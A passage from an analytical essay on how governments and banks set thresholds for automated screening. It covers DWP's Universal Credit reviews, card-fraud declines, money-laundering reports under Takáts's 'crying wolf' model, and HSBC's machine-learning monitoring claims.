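DWP's much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, looks for mistakes in existing Universal Credit claims. It selects most claims with simple rules rather than machine learning, and a few at random. DWP publishes the results by year, so readers can see what happened as volume grew. The table uses data from the National Audit Office and DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

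| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Found incorrect | 7,630 | 48,180 | 187,800 |
| Found correct | 16,550 | 153,950 | 735,830 |
| Share found incorrect | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Share DWP had expected | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Staff days per review | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Estimated savings per review | £1,530 | £1,140 | £980 |
| Estimated savings per incorrect claim | £4,850 | £4,770 | £4,800 |

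*The first year began in August 2022. Some figures are calculated from the published totals.*

Reviews grew 38-fold in two years, and reviews that found nothing wrong grew 44-fold. The hit rate may have fallen because DWP started with the most suspicious claims and worked its way down. But Universal Credit overpayments also fell, from 12.4% of spending in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25, so there was less to find, which alone might explain the last drop in the hit rate. Reviewers may also have missed more, since they spent about half as long on each claim as the year before. The National Audit Office treats the faster pace as a productivity gain, and it may be one, since many reviewers had been new to the job.

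A savings target drove this growth. In December 2021 DWP expected the programme to save £2 billion by 2026–27. By 2025 the target had risen to £13.6 billion, to be saved by March 2030. DWP planned for 5,930 full-time reviewers but could not recruit enough, so it hired the outsourcing company TP, which had about 2,600 people on the work by January 2025. If each review saved as much as in 2024–25, DWP would need to carry out about 2.5 million reviews a year for five years to hit the target, up from 0.9 million in 2024–25.

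DWP's closest equivalent to an error limit was the hit rate it expected. It lowered that rate each year, missed it each year and kept expanding. This made financial sense because, if a review costs £310 and each incorrect claim saves £4,800, reviews pay for themselves as long as at least about 6.5% of them find an incorrect claim. At that break-even rate, more than 93% of the people under review would have done nothing wrong. That is about the same share as in Michigan's automated cases, although a request for payslips is much less serious than a finding of fraud.

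Whether targeting spared honest claimants from review depends on the error rate assumed for random checks. When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, it found errors in 24%, more than the 20% in its targeted reviews. At that rate, it could have found the same 187,800 incorrect claims with about 780,000 random checks, fewer than the number of targeted reviews it made. DWP objects that the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while its reviewers look for larger ones. In its equality analysis, DWP concluded that targeting raised the share of reviews that found errors by about 12 percentage points. If so, random reviews would find errors in about 8% of claims, and DWP would have needed 2.3 million reviews to find the same number of incorrect claims. The second comparison is probably fairer, provided that reviewers applied the same standard to targeted and randomly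 selected claims.

Even on the favourable comparison, targeting spared people from review only relative to a random search that would find the same number of errors. DWP used its selection rules to support far more reviews, and never planned to hold the number of errors constant. In 2024–25 it reviewed about 736,000 claimants who had nothing wrong with their claims.

Reviewers sometimes find that DWP has paid a claimant too little. But DWP judges the programme mainly by savings, which count past overpayments found and future ones prevented, so finding an underpayment doesn't count towards the target. In 2025–26 people missed out on £3.7 billion because they had not told DWP about their full circumstances, and DWP could use a model to find them too.

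### More models and access to bank data

The checks may well be working. Universal Credit overpayments fell again in 2025–26, to 8.5% of spending, the lowest rate since the benefit's full introduction. The National Audit Office attributes most of the fall to less fraud involving earnings. DWP now aims to cut overpayments across the welfare system to 2.8% by 2028–29. The target limits the mistakes DWP misses, but not the number of correct claims it may review.

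UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply to an MP who asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year and how many of the referrals had proved right. DWP gave no numbers and said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That statement does not cover the model for advances, which sends cases to caseworkers for review. DWP also said that the savings target for all work on fraud, error and debt is £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, and that it is paying for up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff.

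By 2025 DWP was developing four more models. Three look for undeclared self-employed earnings, savings or partners, and the fourth helps DWP correct existing claims. In November 2026 DWP was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Such a model could make the reviews more accurate. If it doubled the hit rate to 40%, DWP could find as many incorrect claims as in 2024–25 with about 470,000 reviews, and the number of people reviewed with no error found would fall from 736,000 to 282,000. If DWP kept the number of reviews constant, it would find twice as many incorrect claims and still review 554,000 people with no error found. Honest claimants would benefit either way, but much less under the second plan, which a department with a savings target has good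 reason to prefer. If DWP doubled the number of reviews at the new hit rate, 1.1 million people would be reviewed with no error found.

DWP could previously demand information from a bank only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 also lets it require banks, without such grounds, to look for signs that people on certain benefits may not be entitled to them. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains that the banks do not hand over full statements. Before the law passed, DWP expected the new powers as a whole to save £1.5 billion by 2029–30.

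Ministers say the checks will also help claimants, because DWP will spot overpayments before people build up large debts (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is plausible for someone who has gone over the savings limit without realising it, but less comforting for someone who is looking after a relative's money and has to prove it. The law requires an independent review of how DWP uses the bank checks, and the reviewer could publish how many flagged accounts belong to people who were entitled to their benefits.

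## Bank screening for payment fraud and money laundering

Banks also screen accounts for payment fraud and money laundering, and the penalties for missing them are very different. A bank that lets a thief's payment through may have to cover the loss, while one that blocks a legitimate payment annoys a customer. Money laundering, which means moving illegally obtained money so that it looks legitimate, seldom costs the bank anything directly. But the bank must report suspicious activity to the government, which can fine it if it doesn't.

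### Approving or declining a purchase

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card has about a second to respond. Its software scores the purchase for fraud risk, based on the customer's habits, the device, the location and known frauds. If the score is above a threshold, the bank declines the purchase or asks the customer to confirm it. A false decline is a legitimate purchase that the bank refuses.

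Banks try to stop fraud before the money leaves, because it is hard to recover afterwards. FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover money sent abroad. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses from people and companies that year. Its partners froze half of the money and returned $95.5 million, or about 26%.

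Either the bank or the shop bears the loss from a stolen card, depending on the card network's rules and how the shop checked the buyer. When the bank declines an honest purchase (a false decline), the shop loses a sale, but the bank loses only a small fee unless the customer switches to another card. A bank that earns $1.50 on a $100 purchase, and would lose the full $100 if it were fraudulent, gains by declining whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 1.5%, even though more than 98 in 100 purchases at that threshold are honest. If each false decline also drives away future business, raising the bank's total loss to $10, the best threshold for the bank rises to about 9%.

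The same costs determine how a bank would use a better model. In this invented example, 1,000 out of one million $100 purchases are fraudulent, and the bank bears the losses.

| Setting | Frauds stopped | False declines | Bank's gain if a false decline costs it $1.50 | Bank's gain if a false decline costs it $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 600 | 5,400 | – | – |
| New model, same frauds stopped | 600 | 2,400 | $4,500 | $30,000 |
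| New model, same false declines | 800 | 5,400 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

A bank that ignored customers' annoyance at declined purchases would stop more fraud, but fear of losing those customers would lead it to decline fewer honest purchases instead. If shops bore the fraud losses, the bank would gain nothing directly from stopping more fraud.

European Union rules also let banks use accuracy gains to make fewer identity checks. Since September 2019, a payment company has been able to skip the second identity check, such as a code sent to a phone, on online card purchases that its software rates as low-risk. To do so, it must keep fraud to no more than 0.13% of the value of its online card payments for purchases up to €100, 0.06% for those up to €250 and 0.01% for those up to €500. A company that cuts its fraud rate from 0.10% to 0.05% can therefore skip the check on purchases up to €250 instead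 of €100. As in aviation, companies may operate right up to a set limit, but this limit applies to the rate of fraud, so total losses can still grow if payment volume rises.

National fraud totals cannot show which of these choices banks made. Losses fall when criminals switch to another kind of crime, and crime statistics don't count honest customers whose cards are declined. Measuring the effect of a better model would require fraud losses, false declines and approval rates from the same bank before and after it adopted the model.

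### Fraudsters' accounts in Hong Kong

*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, describes how four banks used AI. It does not give any of those three figures, but two of the cases concern the accounts that fraudsters use to receive stolen money. Criminals often pay people, known as money mules, for the use of their accounts. Banks have more reason to look for mules when they share the victims' losses. Since October 2024, British rules have required the sending and receiving banks to split the refund for many scams in which the victim makes the payment.

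One digital bank in Hong Kong trained software on the photographs that people submit when they open an account. The software looked for suspicious backgrounds and faces that recur across accounts, and it linked more than 200 accounts through details such as similar furniture. HKMA reports that the bank detected 30% more mule accounts. Alerts from its later transaction monitoring fell by 25%, largely because it had turned criminals away when they applied. HKMA does not report how many honest applicants the bank rejected, which could include flatmates whose photographs show the same furniture.

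A larger bank built a machine-learning model that rated 42% of customers as high-risk, whereas the older rules had rated them as medium-risk. HKMA presents this as better detection, but a lower threshold for the high-risk rating would have the same effect. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many of these customers turned out to be money mules.

The number of payments over Hong Kong's instant payment system grew to 3.3 times its earlier level in four years. If a bank's own payments grew as fast, it would have to cut the share it wrongly stops by 70% to keep the number of wrongly stopped payments constant. Customers created this extra volume, and a bank may need better software merely to keep up with it.

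Banks can make false alarms less disruptive by asking customers to confirm flagged payments. HSBC has sent fraud alerts to customers' phones so that they can say whether a payment is theirs, according to PYMNTS's *How HSBC Uses AI To Boost Its Digital Banking Immune System*. A wrong flag then delays the customer by a few seconds instead of stopping the purchase, so the bank can flag more payments.

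### From alert to report

Screening for money laundering is slower. Software looks for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, the amount above which American banks must report any cash transaction. Each match produces an alert. An employee investigates and either closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report, which police and other agencies can search. There are therefore two thresholds, one for raising an alert and one for filing a report.

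A false alert takes up an investigator's time, and the bank may have to call a customer about a legal payment. A needless report takes the bank only the time needed to write it, which FinCEN once estimated at between half an hour and three hours. The customer usually never learns of the report, so the bank is unlikely to lose business over it.

Failing to raise alerts can be much more expensive for banks than raising them. O'Connor, in *"Serious weaknesses" in transaction monitoring cost HSBC £63.9m penalty*, reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its monitoring between 2010 and 2018, and concludes that banks must document their reasons for the thresholds they set. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, including one on TD Bank.

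### How banks come to cry wolf

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how such penalties affect banks' reporting. A bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets an imperfect signal of whether a transfer is suspicious. It then decides whether to report the transfer, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but there is no penalty for reporting a legal transfer.

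The bank stays silent about a transfer only if a report would cost more than the fine it risks:

cost of a report > chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transfers are laundering. The bank's monitoring marks 10,000 transfers as suspicious, and 910 of these are laundering. Of the other 90,000, 90 are laundering, or one in 1,000. A report costs $100, and the government discovers 1% of unreported laundering. If the fine is $5 million, the bank expects to pay an average of $50 in fines for each unmarked transfer it doesn't report, so it reports only the 10,000 suspicious ones. If the fine is $20 million, the expected fine rises to $200, and the bank reports all 100,000.

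The government then learns nothing from the reports. Before, 9.1% of reported transfers were laundering, compared with 0.1% of unreported ones. Now 1% of reported transfers are, which is the base rate. In the model, the government prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had reported nothing, although everyone has paid for the reports. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase because banks start to monitor, then fall. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve".

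A more accurate signal makes a bank less likely to report everything. If better software halves the chance that an ordinary-looking transfer is laundering, the fine at which the bank starts reporting every transfer doubles from $10 million to $20 million. Takáts adds that the government would also investigate unreported transfers less, which raises this threshold further. But cheaper reporting lowers it. If the same software also drafts reports and cuts their cost from $100 to $25, the threshold falls to $5 million, half its original level. A bank facing a $6 million fine would then report ordinary-looking transfers that it would not have reported with the old software.

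Takáts suggests lower fines for failing to report, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fee revenue to the banking industry as a whole. A fee would make banks pay for needless reports, much as they pay for false declines. The best fine falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate harder and a bank that stayed silent would already be more likely to be caught.

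The model depends on the government seeing only whether a bank filed a report. Real reports include an explanation, and a bank could also send its risk score. Excessive reporting would then do less damage, because the police could start with the strongest cases.

The evidence is mixed. The number of suspicious transaction reports from American banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines also rose, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits Takáts's model, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, which compare reports from Italian banks before and after inspections.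 Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. But Italian banks may have been on the rising part of Takáts's curve, where more pressure still produces useful information.

### Nearly five million reports

American banks and other firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, an increase of about 12%. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, but faster growth of 8% in one year. Banks and credit unions filed a little over half of those. At half an hour to three hours each, 4.8 million reports would take 2.4 million to 14.4 million hours to write.

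FinCEN does not publish the share of reports that anyone uses. It offers several partial measures:

- About 12% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal branch in 2025 began with a bank filing, usually a suspicious activity report.
- In 89% of that branch's new cases, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing.
- Five FBI programmes counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named people they were investigating.
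- Agencies searched the database almost 64 million times.

The first figure shows that reports do start investigations, but it is a share of investigations, not of reports. The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes routine reports of large cash payments, of which there were 21.5 million in 2025. A suspect can easily appear in one that contributed nothing to the case. The FBI's 20,000 equal about one in 240 of the year's suspicious activity reports. That ratio is not an estimate of how many reports are useful, since 464 agencies can search the database and a report may matter years later. About nine in ten users who answered a survey found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

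### HSBC's new monitoring system

HSBC, the British bank fined £63.9 million, checks about 980 million transactions a month. Its old system applied fixed rules, and investigators spent much of their time on false alarms. In 2021, HSBC and Google piloted a machine-learning system they had developed to score customers using their transactions, profiles and earlier suspicious activity. According to HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the bank now finds two to four times as much financial crime, with 60% fewer "false positive cases". The HKMA gives the same figures for an unnamed global bank, almost certainly HSBC, but they appear to come from the bank itself.

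Google Cloud, which sells the system, describes the 60% as a fall in all alerts. The difference matters because correct alerts have increased. The table assumes that 5% of the old system's alerts were worth reporting.

| | Alerts | Worth reporting | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| New system, if all alerts fell by 60% | 400 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 25–50% |
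| New system, if false alerts fell by 60% | 480–580 | 100–200 | 380 | 21–34% |

On either reading, HSBC's system separates suspicious customers from others much better than the rules did, because raising the threshold alone would have found less.

Some of the gain went to greater volume, however. According to O'Donogue in *INSIGHT*, Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, said the bank had found more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as it did under the rules. HSBC therefore cut the mistakes that take up its investigators' time and increased the output that protects it from fines, as its incentives would predict. This may also benefit the public if the added reports are as strong as the old ones.

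Nobody outside HSBC can tell whether it is detecting more financial crime. In the bank's figures, "financial crime" apparently means activity that its staff considered worth reporting, and few reported customers ever face a court that could confirm the suspicion. If investigators lowered the bar for filing a report, the bank would seem to have detected more crime. HSBC's *Technology* says the bank filed nearly 137,000 reports in 2025, but without figures for earlier years, this total does not show how much volume grew. HSBC has not published the old and new thresholds, the number of alerts, or an estimate of the laundering it still misses.

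It is also unclear how much checking HSBC's investigators now do. The HKMA says investigations became about 50% faster. If each takes half as long and there are 60% fewer, investigators need only a fifth of the time they used to spend. HSBC could have used the time saved to study difficult cases or write the extra reports, or it could have employed fewer people. Investigations may be faster because the software gathers the evidence, as Maven does for military analysts, rather than because investigators look less carefully.

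HSBC makes even stronger claims for a second system, which maps connections between customers. Celent's *HSBC’s GSNA* (2026), an award summary, credits it with a 360% increase in detection and 55% fewer cases in the countries that use it, and with a reduction in false positives of just over 30%. These figures cannot all describe the same cases, because if correct detections more than quadrupled while total cases fell by 55%, false positives must have fallen by more than 55%.

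A regional bank in Hong Kong kept its periodic customer reviews and older monitoring, and added its model's score to catch more criminals. HKMA explains that other banks use such scores to replace the periodic reviews, which reduces work. The regional bank had first used machine learning to sort its many existing alerts, so that its staff had time for the new ones.

Large banks' decisions matter nationally because the ten largest filers sent about 45% of American reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. If better software led all ten to double their reports, the national total would rise from 4.7 million to about 6.8 million, even if other firms filed no more than before. The agencies that read the reports would then need better software too.

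### Changing what banks are punished for

American regulators are trying to reduce the pressure to report everything. In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed that banks put more of their effort into higher-risk customers and activities, and the Federal Reserve followed with its own proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected fine for missing a single transfer, so banks would have less reason to report ordinary-looking ones.

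Banks may not trust the change at first. In August 2026, a month after the Federal Reserve's proposal, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a securities broker. The violations were wilful, but a cautious compliance officer may focus more on the size of the fine than on the intent. On 3 December, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the global standards, and two other international bodies concluded that the United States was falling short against money laundering (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). Regulators could respond to such criticism with larger fines, which would encourage more defensive reports.

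The regulators also made it easier for banks to resolve doubts before filing. A bank may not reveal that it has filed a report, and some banks had apparently concluded that they should say very little to the customer. A joint statement in September clarified that they may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. A good answer could make a report unnecessary, much as a customer can clear a flagged card purchase by confirming it on their phone, but the question could also warn a launderer.

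None of this makes a needless report expensive for the bank, and regulators still tend to count reports as achievements. HKMA writes that "effectiveness — not volume of reporting — will define success", yet the first figure it gives under the global bank's "measurable outcomes" is the 137,000 reports. A better measure would be the share of each bank's reports that an investigator opened and found useful. Agencies already search FinCEN's database electronically, so FinCEN may be able to calculate at least the share that investigators opened. If it told each bank the result, the bank could train its software on what investigators used as well as on what its own staff chose to report.
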